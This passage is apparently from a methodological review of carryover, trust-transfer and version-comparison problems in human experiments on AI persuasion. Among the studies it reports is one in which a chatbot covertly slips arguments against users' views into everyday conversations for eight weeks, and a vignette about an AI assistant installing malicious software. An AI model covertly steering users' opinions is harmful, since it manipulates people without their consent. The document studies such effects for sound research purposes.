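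Suspicion can also favour the stronger persuader. Velez and colleagues' open argument changed far more minds than a covert version and was far easier to notice. If the more forceful of two models puts people on guard, its rival persuades less when it comes second, and the forceful model's lead looks too large. The last two rows of the table above show how much the two possibilities can differ. Researchers would need to know which model made people more suspicious before they could guess the direction of the bias.

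Experience with a chatbot may make people more receptive instead. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions, and participants in every group came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. The chatbot did not have to persuade them of anything for this to happen, and these more favorable views could offset some of the resistance that persuasion creates.

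### Many conversations on different issues

Hackenburg and colleagues' data come closest to showing the effects of repeated AI persuasion across issues. Participants in the three attitude studies could return for several sessions, and most did. Each of a participant's sessions within a study covered a different policy. The fourth study, on charitable donations, allowed only one session.

Each time someone arrived, the software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that talked about a neutral subject. A person's previous partner did not determine the next one, as it would in a counterbalanced study of two models, so people who met an AI in a given session should have had much the same mix of earlier partners as those who met a human. Earlier conversations could still change how persuasive each side was, but they were unlikely to put either at a systematic disadvantage.

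The main statistical model predicted a person's attitude after a conversation from five things:

- their attitude just before it
- the issue
- the type of partner
- the number of conversations they had already had, which the researchers called "attempt"
- an adjustment for each participant and each persuader, to allow for people who always give high ratings or are unusually persuasive

The pre-conversation rating is the fresh baseline described above. The "attempt" term allows ratings to drift up or down by a constant amount with each further conversation, whoever the partner is. That would cover people generally giving lower ratings when tired. It cannot capture AI becoming less persuasive as people gain experience, because that would require a separate "attempt" term for each type of partner. It also does not distinguish someone whose last partner was a persuasive AI from someone whose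 last partner discussed a neutral subject.

As a check on repeat participation, Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed only people's first sessions and found that AI was still more persuasive than humans. This rules out earlier sessions as the source of the advantage, but its size may have changed in later sessions. For example, the result would be consistent with an AI lead of 4 points in first sessions and 7 points later, or the reverse. The main text gives no estimate by session number.

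The researchers took one precaution against carryover from the questionnaire. They never asked participants whether they thought their partner was human or AI, because most people had several conversations and the question might have affected later ones.

### An early persuasion task followed by a second experiment

Velez and colleagues ran two persuasion experiments on the same people, a few weeks apart. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. In late July 2026, they paid participants to discuss social media with it. They randomized whether the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account.

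The one-sided version moved views by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for most of the next two months. About nine weeks after the task, it was down to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The main experiment began on 4 August, when the researchers assigned 3,160 of these people to one of three groups:

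- *Stealth.* For eight weeks, the chatbot slipped in a sentence or two against the person's view of basic income whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening.
- *Control.* The chatbot had no such instruction.
- *Overt.* People used the same unmodified chatbot as the control group for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income as part of the final survey.

Stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt chat shifted them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The stealth chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, since it brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and never did so with 40% of its users.

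The paper doesn't explain why the overt group came from users of the unmodified chatbot, but the choice avoids most of the problems described above. If these people had spent eight weeks with the stealth version, some would already have changed their minds, heard the arguments or grown suspicious. The overt and control groups had the same treatment until the last survey, and their attitudes just before the final chat differed by only 0.009 standard deviations. The estimate of 0.36 is therefore for people the study had not yet tried to persuade about basic income. But nobody received both kinds of persuasion, so the study can't show whether weeks of hints make people more or less open to a direct argument. A fourth group that received stealth persuasion and then the overt chat would have shown this.

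The social media task offers another way to look for carryover. The researchers assigned people to the basic-income groups independently of which version of the task they had received, so the task shouldn't bias the main results. Because of this, they could also compare how far the overt chat moved people who had earlier heard the one-sided case with how far it moved those who had heard the balanced one, but they report no such test.

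A rough calculation suggests that comparing the overt effect between two halves of the sample would detect only a large difference. The overt effect has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of 0.027, and the comparison would double this to about 0.054. A study this large could reliably detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations or more, which is two-fifths of the overt effect. Both halves would also have discussed social media with a chatbot, and the difference between a covertly one-sided discussion and a balanced one may be too subtle to make people wary.

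Another comparison is consistent with carryover but doesn't establish it. Before the main study, the researchers tested single conversations about basic income on Prolific, where two models shifted attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in the field experiment. People who had used a chatbot for 12 weeks may have become harder to persuade, but the gap could also have other causes, because the Prolific participants came from a different population and took part in a separate experiment.

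### How long does the first effect last?

A washout period for leftover attitude change would have to last until most of the first effect has gone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o was still there a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again after 5 to 10 months, by which time AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In Coppock's 18 experiments, which predate modern chatbots and used articles, videos and question wording, an average of 44% of the effect remained after about ten days.

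The last column of the next table uses the earlier result for persistence to show how much a pooled estimate would understate the difference between two models that argue for the same side. This applies if researchers measured both shifts from people's original attitudes and the same share of each model's effect remained.

| Evidence | Time since persuasion | Share of effect left | Understatement |
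|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock, all 18 experiments | 10 days | 44% | 22% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media task | 3 weeks | 60% | 30% |
| Coppock, op-eds only | 30 days | 50% | 25% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% | 18–21% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media task | 9 weeks | 16% | 8% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% | 7% |

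These shares come from different topics and people, so they can't be combined into a single curve. Still, none suggests that a break of an hour or a day would be enough. Waiting slightly longer may not help much either. In Coppock's op-ed study, the effect fell to 52% after ten days and was still 50% after thirty. Coppock's explanation is that people give a new argument too much weight at first, then soon give it less but continue to take it into account.

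How long persuasion lasts also depends on its content. For most of the experiments, Coppock predicted which effects would last. Those expected to last, mainly because they gave people new information, kept 58% of their strength after ten days, compared with 18% for those that mostly brought existing concerns to mind. In the attitude studies, Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI persuaders to rely on information, which probably has more durable effects. A washout period that is long enough for an experiment on question wording could therefore be much too short for a factual argument with a chatbot.

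How long these effects last can vary widely between trials. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot, some of them discussing how Republicans think about environmental policy. Most of the resulting warmth towards Republicans faded within a week.

By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that the persuasive effect had not faded after two weeks. It measured the proportional change in people's moral judgements towards the chatbot's goal. The gap between a persuasive and a neutral chatbot was 0.107 at first and 0.128 later. The analysis covered only about 50 people, and each of them used both chatbots, so carryover from one to the other could have affected the result.

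Repeating the same questions can also make an effect seem to persist. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested whether help from a fact-checking chatbot left people better at telling true claims from false ones a week later. Some of the claims appeared in both surveys. In the US sample, the apparent lasting effect came entirely from people having seen the claims before. A persuasion study that asks about the same policy three or four times could have a similar problem.

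Two persuaders' effects may also fade at different rates, which makes the bias harder to predict. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, AI had kept 14% of its effect and human persuaders had kept 5%. AI's original lead over human persuaders was 5.6 points, and its remaining effect was 1.5 points larger than theirs. If a study had the same people talk with both, 5 to 10 months apart, and measured change from their original attitudes, its pooled estimate would still understate AI's lead by 0.75 points, or 13%.

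Most of the leftover attitude change therefore seems to take at least two months to fade, and by then some participants will have dropped out and many will have used other chatbots. Measuring attitudes again before the second chat takes a minute and removes the same problem, as long as the first effect is no longer changing quickly. Neither approach can be relied on to remove suspicion. The follow-up studies measure how long opinions last, and a person could easily forget a chatbot's arguments but remember that it had tried to manipulate them.

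### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly exposed some people to AI persuasion and others to none, then measured how much a later AI persuaded each group. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because it included only comparisons between independent groups. Even that rule didn't limit it to people's first exposure, since one of its seven studies was the quiz in which each participant faced the same persuader ten times.

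Existing data could answer this question at least partly. The persuader in the quiz was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues could compare people's responses to the second question by the kind of argument they met on the first. Unlike the comparison based on who held firm, this would not mix the effect of a misleading argument with the traits of the people who resisted it.

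Researchers could use Hackenburg and colleagues' public data to test for carryover across issues. They could compare AI's effect in the second session among people who had first met a persuasive AI with its effect among people who had first had the neutral chat. If the effect were smaller in the first group, that would suggest that AI persuasion builds resistance. The main difficulty is that people chose whether to return. If a pushy first chatbot drove away those who disliked it most, the people who returned would be unusually tolerant of persuasion, and the test could miss the resistance.

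## How does using one AI system affect trust in the next?

People form their trust in an unfamiliar chatbot during the study, whereas they usually already have an opinion on a topic like the minimum wage. Using another chatbot first can affect this trust in four ways, which don't all bias a comparison in the same direction.

In a contrast effect, people judge the second system against the first. An average chatbot seems better after a poor one and worse after an excellent one, so contrast widens the measured difference between systems. In a transfer effect, people treat their experience with the first system as evidence about AI in general. A poor chatbot then lowers the rating of the next one and a good chatbot raises it, which narrows the measured difference.

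Anchoring means holding on to an early impression and adjusting too little to new evidence. If people carry their impression of the first system over to the second, their ratings of the two will be too close together. People may also learn to check a chatbot's answers, which can bias the comparison. The direction of that bias depends on which system led them to start checking and which system's errors they then find.

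The examples in the next table are invented. As in the earlier trust example, newcomers rate A at 60 and B at 66, so the true difference is 6 points. The last three rows assume that checking lowers A's rating by 6 points and B's by 2, because A makes more errors.

| What using the first system does | B after A | A after B | B minus A in period 2 | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
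| Contrast moves the second rating 4 points away from the first | 70 | 56 | 14 | 10 |
| Transfer passes on half of people's disappointment, if they had expected 70 | 61 | 58 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Anchoring pulls the second rating a third of the way towards the first | 64 | 62 | 2 | 4 |
| Either system teaches people to check | 64 | 54 | 10 | 8 |
| Only A teaches people to check | 64 | 60 | 4 | 5 |
| Only B teaches people to check | 66 | 54 | 12 | 9 |

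In the transfer example, the bias would be the same if people had expected less. With an expectation of 50, both systems would be pleasant surprises. B would get 71 after A, and A would get 68 after B, so the second-period difference would again be 3. If a share k of the surprise carries over to the next system, the pooled estimate is (1 − k/2)τ, the same form as for leftover persuasion. This assumes that good surprises carry over as much as bad ones. If only disappointments carry over, two chatbots that both meet or exceed people's expectations would cause no bias.

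Contrast and transfer can also happen together. Someone who has just used an unreliable chatbot may trust chatbots less in general and still think the next one is better by comparison. If the two effects are equally strong, they cancel out.

### When one system fails

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 people in total, on whether an AI's failure damages the reputation of other AIs. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would get the calculations wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar in a sample of people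 who worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to how similar people think AI systems are. Participants rated a group of algorithms as more similar to one another than a group of people doing the same work, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. The gap disappeared when participants read that the algorithms or people had little in common. If the same is true of chatbots, a study that presents two models in identical windows, labelled "Chatbot 1" and "Chatbot 2", may encourage transfer between them.

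Across the four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalise more from an AI's errors than from a person's. The researchers attribute this largely to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

Both groups in Longoni and colleagues' comparison read about a failure. The half-point gap between them therefore shows that people generalize more from AI failures than from human ones, but not how much one AI's failure lowers trust in the next. Measuring that drop requires a group that saw no failure.

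In the second experiment of *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal, described as either an AI or a human. Ezal either installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, or followed standard procedure. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general were to act immorally.

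When Ezal was an AI, the misconduct raised the rating of Ezal from 2.38 to 5.17 and the rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61. The second increase was about two-fifths as large as the first. When Ezal was human, the misconduct did not detectably change the rating of humans in general.

If two-fifths of people's reaction to the first chatbot carried over to the second, the pooled estimate would understate the difference between the two by about a fifth. Two-fifths is probably too high for a real comparison, because these participants didn't meet a second AI whose own behaviour could change their minds. They were also making moral judgements about a story, and someone may think a chatbot is capable of wrongdoing but still trust it to summarise a report.

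Whether trust transfers from one AI system to the next seems to depend on whether people put both in the same category. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician performed poorly, trust in the technician fell, but there was no significant effect on trust in the AI. This evidence is only suggestive, because the analysis didn't test whether the two effects differed.

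People can put two systems in the same category even when the systems do different jobs. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) report in *One Bad Apple* that people who have seen one algorithm perform poorly become less willing to use unrelated ones.

### Older evidence from aviation

Aviation researchers had asked the same question about much simpler machines. A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails might lose trust in only that feature, or in the car's other automated features too. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) calls the first response component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust.

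Keller and Rice tested the two possibilities around 2010 in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. They had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each gauge with its own automated aid. One aid was more reliable, but participants tended to treat the two as a unit.

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) extended the test to eight gauges. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. The faulty aid made people less willing to act on the perfect aids' warnings or to assume all was well when those aids stayed silent. False alarms did more damage than missed failures.

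These experiments measured what people did, so they complement the studies in which people only read about an AI. They also show that one system's failures can reduce trust in others that perform well, since people relied less on seven flawless aids because of one faulty one. But the faulty aid was still running alongside the others, so people kept seeing its errors. In a study with two chatbots, people have stopped using the first by the time they use the second.

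### Do early or late errors matter more?

Whether people carry an impression from one AI system to the next depends partly on how they weigh old evidence against new. Carryover from the first system would be stronger if they gave early evidence too much weight, and weaker if they gave recent evidence too much weight (recency bias), because they would then judge the second system mainly on what it had just done.

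Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, looked for such effects within a single system. Each of 364 people watched an AI classify 14 images while imagining they were either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, mild or serious, which came first, last or at a random point. Each person saw only one version and rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

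Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, and was 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of timing to recency bias. One participant who saw an early mistake described the classifier as going "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

The evidence for recency bias is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The overall effect of timing was highly significant when the analysis included people who saw no mistakes, but only just significant without them (p = 0.047). The study had about 23 people per version. The only significant differences between individual versions were in the military scenario, between a serious mistake at the end and either a mild mistake or none. None was between a serious mistake at the end and the same mistake at the start,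 which would have been the clearest test of timing.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025, presented at AAAI 2026) found a small effect in the other direction. Its two experiments involved 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box marking where an AI had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The AI didn't exist, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong.

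In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images. The boxes were right 60% of the time for everyone, but the order differed. For one group, accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The researchers then measured three outcomes:

- *Agreement with the AI*, meaning how far the participant's final box overlapped with the AI's. When the AI's box was wrong and the image was hard, agreement was 0.19 among people who had seen most of the errors early and 0.24 in the other two groups.
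- *Quality of feedback*, meaning how far the participant's box covered the real face. This was 0.75 or 0.76 in all three groups.
- *Rated trust and accuracy*, averaged over four questions on a 7-point scale. The scores were 3.06 for the group with early errors, 3.13 for the group with late errors and 3.11 for the group in between.

Early errors made people slightly less willing to accept doubtful boxes later, but the order of errors had no detectable effect on how much they said they trusted the AI. In an earlier study by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues (2021), people who saw correct outputs first came to rely on the system too much, while those who saw errors first underestimated it, according to Pesenti and colleagues. Participants in that study chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system, which may be why first impressions mattered more.

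The two newer studies don't necessarily conflict. Freel and colleagues' classifier made a single mistake, sometimes a shocking one, and some participants rated it immediately afterwards. The boxes in Pesenti and colleagues' study were wrong 40% of the time, so no single error would have stood out. Both studies varied the order of one system's right and wrong outputs, so they help explain how people form an impression but don't measure carryover between two products.

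### Does using the second system erase the effect?

Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to comparing two systems, because its 354 participants believed the AI had changed halfway through. In the first session, the boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the AI supposedly updated itself using people's feedback. The second session was identical for everyone, with boxes that were right 60% of the time.

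By the end, the groups looked almost the same. Agreement in the second session averaged 0.63 among people who had first used the 40% version, 0.62 among those who had used the 60% version and 0.61 among those who had used the 80% version. Their trust scores were 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34, and the quality of their feedback was 0.78 in every group. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they know that a model has been updated.

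The result is encouraging, but the study may not have created much of a difference in trust to carry over. The researchers checked that the first session had worked as intended by showing that people agreed less with the less accurate versions. This would happen even if trust were equal, since people who can see that a box is wrong will move it. Participants could often find the face themselves, so they may never have depended much on the AI. A modest effect on trust is also possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust scores between the 40% and 80% groups, calculated from the reported spread of answers, is roughly −0.3 to +0.35 on the 7-point scale.

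An experiment with three tasks found clearer carryover. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI to spot grammar errors, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with the tasks in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants estimated its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 before each task and after each of its ten questions. On every question, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer.

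People who ended one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so part of this could reflect some people being more optimistic about AI, although the analysis adjusted for lasting differences between participants. However, the order of the tasks was random, and when the analysis left out people's beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted their starting estimate in the next.

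Biswas and colleagues regard this carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a model's performance on one task can be some evidence of its general ability. For the same reason, someone who lowers their expectations of chatbot B after a bad experience with chatbot A may be reasoning sensibly. But the comparison is still biased if the researchers want to know how newcomers would rate B.

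How quickly a difference in expectations fades depends on how fast people learn. After each answer, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. Suppose a starting belief counts for as much as ten observed answers, one of the values Biswas and colleagues used as a fallback. After ten answers, half of the original 3-point difference would remain if people followed Bayes' rule, and about 70% of it, or 2 points, would remain if they adjusted half as much at each step.

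If beliefs carried over between two chatbots to the same extent, the pooled estimate would understate the difference between them by about a tenth at that point. Two chatbots with different names might produce less carryover than one AI doing two tasks. But participants in this experiment learned immediately whether each answer was right. People in an ordinary conversation often can't tell, so their expectations may take longer to change.

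Earlier trust may continue to affect later trust even after repeated experience. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people worked with a robot that sometimes failed, and their trust in it before a failure predicted their trust afterwards. Where the failure came in the sequence made no detectable difference. But the link between earlier and later trust could also arise because some people trust robots more than others do from the start.

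### Trust ratings and actual reliance

In Biswas and colleagues' study, the carryover in people's beliefs would probably have had little effect on their behaviour. People who thought the AI more accurate let it answer more often, but a 3-point difference in belief corresponded to a difference of only about 1 percentage point in how often they handed it a question. A study could therefore be large enough to detect carryover in estimates of accuracy but too small to detect it in reliance.

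In Pesenti and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw errors early accepted fewer wrong boxes on hard images, even though they rated the AI much as everyone else did. Pesenti and colleagues note that participants seemed unaware of the change. People may have formed a habit of checking the AI without trusting it less.

If a poor first system teaches people to check an AI more carefully, the habit doesn't appear to have survived the supposed update in the second experiment. When the AI's box was wrong, people who had spent the first session with the worst version were, if anything, slightly less accurate than people who had started with the best version (0.68 against 0.70). The difference is small enough to be noise, but it is in the opposite direction from what more careful checking would produce.

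Self-confidence can also change how much people rely on the second system. In Biswas and colleagues' study, among participants who held the same belief about the AI's accuracy, the more self-confident ones let it answer less often. Practice with the first system could therefore reduce reliance on the second without reducing trust in it. Counterbalancing removes this effect if both systems give people the same practice. But if model A explains how to do a task and model B only supplies answers, people who start with A may need less help by the time they reach B, and would then find B's answers less persuasive than newcomers would.

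## What changes when the conditions are successive model versions?

Counterbalancing works because each system comes first for some people. When a developer tests each release as it comes out, everyone uses the old version first, so the effects of practice and fatigue no longer cancel out. Suppose a panel's average trust rating is 60 out of 100 for the old version in March and 66 for the new version in September. Every row of this table would produce those two averages.

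| What happened between March and September | Standalone effect | Period effect | Carryover from the old version | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new version is better | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| People grew more comfortable with chatbots in general | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The new version is slightly better and gains from contrast | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The new version is much better, but people are bored and the old version's errors left them wary | 12 | −3 | −3 | 6 |
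| The new version is worse, but comfort and contrast hide it | −2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

In the earlier notation, the rise equals τ + (m₂ − m₁) + C(old→new). The study yields only two averages, which are too few to separate four unknowns, and recruiting more people would only measure the total more precisely. Unlike in a counterbalanced study, the estimate includes the full period effect and the full carryover.

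Ratings can drift noticeably within a month. During the four weeks before Velez and colleagues' main experiment, participants' average trust in the research platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and ratings of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. If the researchers had switched to a new model at the end of that month, a before-and-after comparison could have shown a 0.15-point gain on each measure that the model did not cause. The social media experiment took place in the third week and may have contributed to the rise.

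Keeping people on one model shows how much their responses change without a switch. For the *Talk2AI* dataset (2026), researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants discussed the same topic with the same model for four weeks, so changes over that time can't come from switching models. They could still come from hearing more arguments about the topic, from practice or from boredom.

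### Which conclusions depend on the order?

*Randomised versus fixed trial order in repeated exposure VR studies* (Alam and Bazilinskyy, 2026) offers a rare comparison of fixed and random orders, using two runs of a virtual-reality experiment in which people stood at a kerb while an automated vehicle approached. Participants held down a trigger whenever crossing felt unsafe. After each trial they gave three ratings from 0 to 100, including one for how well they had understood what the vehicle intended to do.

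Each of the 100 participants completed 40 trials. The trials varied whether the vehicle yielded, whether a display on it signalled its intention, where the participant stood and how far away another pedestrian was. Fifty participants each saw the trials in their own random order, and the other fifty all saw them in the same fixed order.

The overall averages barely differed. People marked crossing as unsafe for 34.0% of the time in the random orders and 34.2% in the fixed order. The only average rating that differed significantly was how much the distance to the other pedestrian had influenced the participant's decision (27.7 in the random orders and 18.8 in the fixed order).

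Conclusions about learning were less stable. Ratings of understanding rose faster in the fixed order, by about a third of a point per trial, or 13 points over the session. But the fixed order had more yielding vehicles early and more vehicles with displays later, so the mix of conditions changed as people gained experience. The difference was no longer significant when Alam and Bazilinskyy replaced a trial's position with the number of relevant trials the person had already seen.

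The matching averages offer little reassurance for comparing model versions, because they combine all 40 conditions and a version comparison depends on the difference between conditions. Alam and Bazilinskyy also tested whether the difference between yielding and non-yielding vehicles was equivalent under the two orders. They could confirm equivalence for how often participants pressed and released the trigger, but not for the time participants marked as unsafe or for their understanding of the vehicle.

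Not every difference between the runs can be attributed to order, because participants weren't randomly assigned to them. The fixed-order run came first, and its participants were about three years younger on average and had less recent experience of virtual reality. In that run, the correlation between a trial's position and the vehicle's display was 0.41, which left some room for statistical adjustment. In a version study where everyone uses the old version first and the new one second, the correlation between version and position is 1, so statistical adjustment can't separate their effects.

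### When the model changes during the study

Researchers who plan to test a single version may end up testing several. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described this as a problem of intervention fidelity, or whether participants receive the treatment the researchers specified. It is the only one of the paper's nine challenges rated as native to language models, with little or no precedent in other trials.

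While designing a study, one expert noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. The developer had updated the model, and the research team could no longer use the earlier snapshot, a saved copy of one exact version. A chatbot can also change when its developer alters the hidden instructions, safety filters or tools around the model. Such changes are more likely during longer studies.

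If a model is updated during a study and some participants get the new version while others still use the old one, the groups may differ for reasons the researchers don't know about. If everyone gets the update at the same time, Paskov and colleagues note, the comparison can remain valid, but it then measures the effect of a changing system.

Velez and colleagues changed their own platform in this second way. Five weeks into the main experiment, only a third of the people assigned to the stealth chatbot had heard it mention basic income. The researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and, a week later, a set of suggested conversation topics. By the end, 60% had heard a mention, which the researchers estimate would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. Every group got the same additions, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the result applies to a platform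 that started steering people towards economics partway through, and the effect would probably have been even smaller without that steering.

In a counterbalanced study, an update can also look like carryover, just as press coverage could in the earlier example. Suppose newcomers rate model A at 60 and model B at 66. A's developer then improves it between the two periods, so newcomers would now rate it 64. B's lead falls from 6 points in the first period to 2 in the second, and researchers who didn't know about the update could easily conclude that people's experience of the first chatbot had affected their ratings of the second.

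The experts propose that developers guarantee access to a fixed snapshot for as long as a study lasts, and give both the model and its surrounding settings explicit version numbers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise advises researchers to pin the model version. In medicine, the CONSORT-AI reporting standard already covers software versions and update policies, and SPIRIT-AI, its companion for trial plans, calls for researchers to say in advance how they will handle updates. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, however, both standards assume a treatment that stays the same. Pinning the study's model also doesn't affect the chatbots that participants use at home.

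### What people bring from earlier versions

Before a new version is released, the public may have used the old one for months, while almost no one has used the new one. Even a between-subjects study then compares a familiar system with an unfamiliar one. Random assignment gives both groups similar experience with the old version on average, but that experience can affect ratings of the two versions differently.

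For example, suppose people who have used neither version would rate the old one at 60 and the new one at 66. Regular users of the old version rate it at 64, because they have learned how to get good answers from it, and also rate the new one at 66. If half the sample are regular users and the rest have used neither, the measured difference is 4 points, even with sound randomisation. That may be the right figure for a company about to upgrade its existing customers, but the standalone effect among people new to both versions is 6 points.

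An update can also invalidate what people have learned about a system's mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that making an AI more accurate can make the people working with it perform worse if the new version makes errors in cases where they had learned to trust the old one. A panel that knows the old version could therefore do worse with the new one than newcomers, who have no such habits.

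That research concerned AI advice on classification tasks rather than open conversation. Participants in the study by Pesenti and colleagues could often check the AI's answers for themselves, and they showed almost no carryover after a supposed update.

Some studies deliberately carry over participants' earlier experience with AI. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to have their usual chatbot write a handoff document that passed their instructions and preferences to the new platform. This made switching easier and the study more realistic. As a result, the platform's trust rating of 3.27 came partly from people whose new chatbot already had information about them.

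Paskov and colleagues' experts suggest measuring participants' experience with AI before a study and randomising separately within each level of experience. One said that a complete novice might gain little from an AI tool but do much better with it after six months of learning. It is easier to ask people how often they use chatbots than which versions they have used, since many won't have noticed when their chatbot changed.

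### Recalling the same panel

Inviting the same people back for each release avoids having to recruit new ones, and it keeps differences between samples from being mistaken for differences between versions. But the people change between releases. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts warned that if researchers return to the same group after six months, its members will perform differently because they are more familiar with language models.

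Leftover persuasion is probably a modest problem over that length of time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up survey, 1.9 points of AI's original 12.9-point effect on attitudes remained. If a new, equally persuasive model moved these people another 12.9 points in the same direction, a developer who measured from their original attitudes would find a 14.8-point effect, overstating the new model's effect by 1.9 points. After a month, with about 40% of the effect left, the overstatement would be roughly 5 points. In the donation study, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

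In the three attitude studies, people who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked with a human. This suggests that AI persuasion didn't drive away more participants than human persuasion did. Those who returned may still have been atypical, and a panel that has stayed for five releases may be mostly people who enjoy testing chatbots.

Familiarity with the experiment itself can last longer than a change of opinion. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues tested this before modern chatbots existed, in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015). Participants completed the same 12 tasks twice, a few days to a month apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time and shrank most among people who had switched conditions.

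A panel that moves from one model version to the next resembles that last group, though none of the 12 tasks involved a conversation with an AI. If the same happens with chatbots, recalling the same panel will make each new version look less persuasive than it is. This error would falsely reassure a developer checking whether its models are becoming more manipulative.

Studies that deceive participants have a further problem, because researchers usually have to reveal the deception afterwards. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments, participants could keep a small bonus or invest it, supposedly for a chance to double it. The debriefing disclosed that no investment had taken place, and everyone had to pass a quiz on it. Anyone who came back to test the next model would know that the investment was fake, and might risk the whole bonus or ignore the offer whatever the chatbot said. A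 longer gap between releases would help only if people forgot the debriefing.

### What developers disclose

Published reports on new models often leave out the details needed to judge these risks. In Google's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 421 people in the UK talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and 189 read flashcards. It is unclear from the report's account of the test whether the two models' groups took part at the same time, or whether people from earlier tests could join. Google also tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, which would have given people more chances to take part twice.

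If the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro came from an earlier study, the comparison would mix the change of model with any change in the participants. Running both groups at the same time would avoid that, but the result would still be imprecise. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models and about half of them changed their beliefs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. The new model could therefore be moderately more persuasive even if the study found no significant difference.

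Akbulut and colleagues describe the method much more fully, but all the chatbots in their nine studies ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the paper doesn't show how Google compares one release with the next. They also don't say in the main text whether the same person could take part in more than one study.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which covers the next release, gives less detail. It reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 on the manipulation test, "the same as Gemini 3 Pro". An odds ratio here compares the odds of an outcome, such as changing one's mind, between chatbot users and people who saw non-AI material (flashcards). If 20% of flashcard readers changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of chatbot users did. The card omits the sample size, the margin of error, when the comparison group took part, and whether anyone had been in an earlier test.

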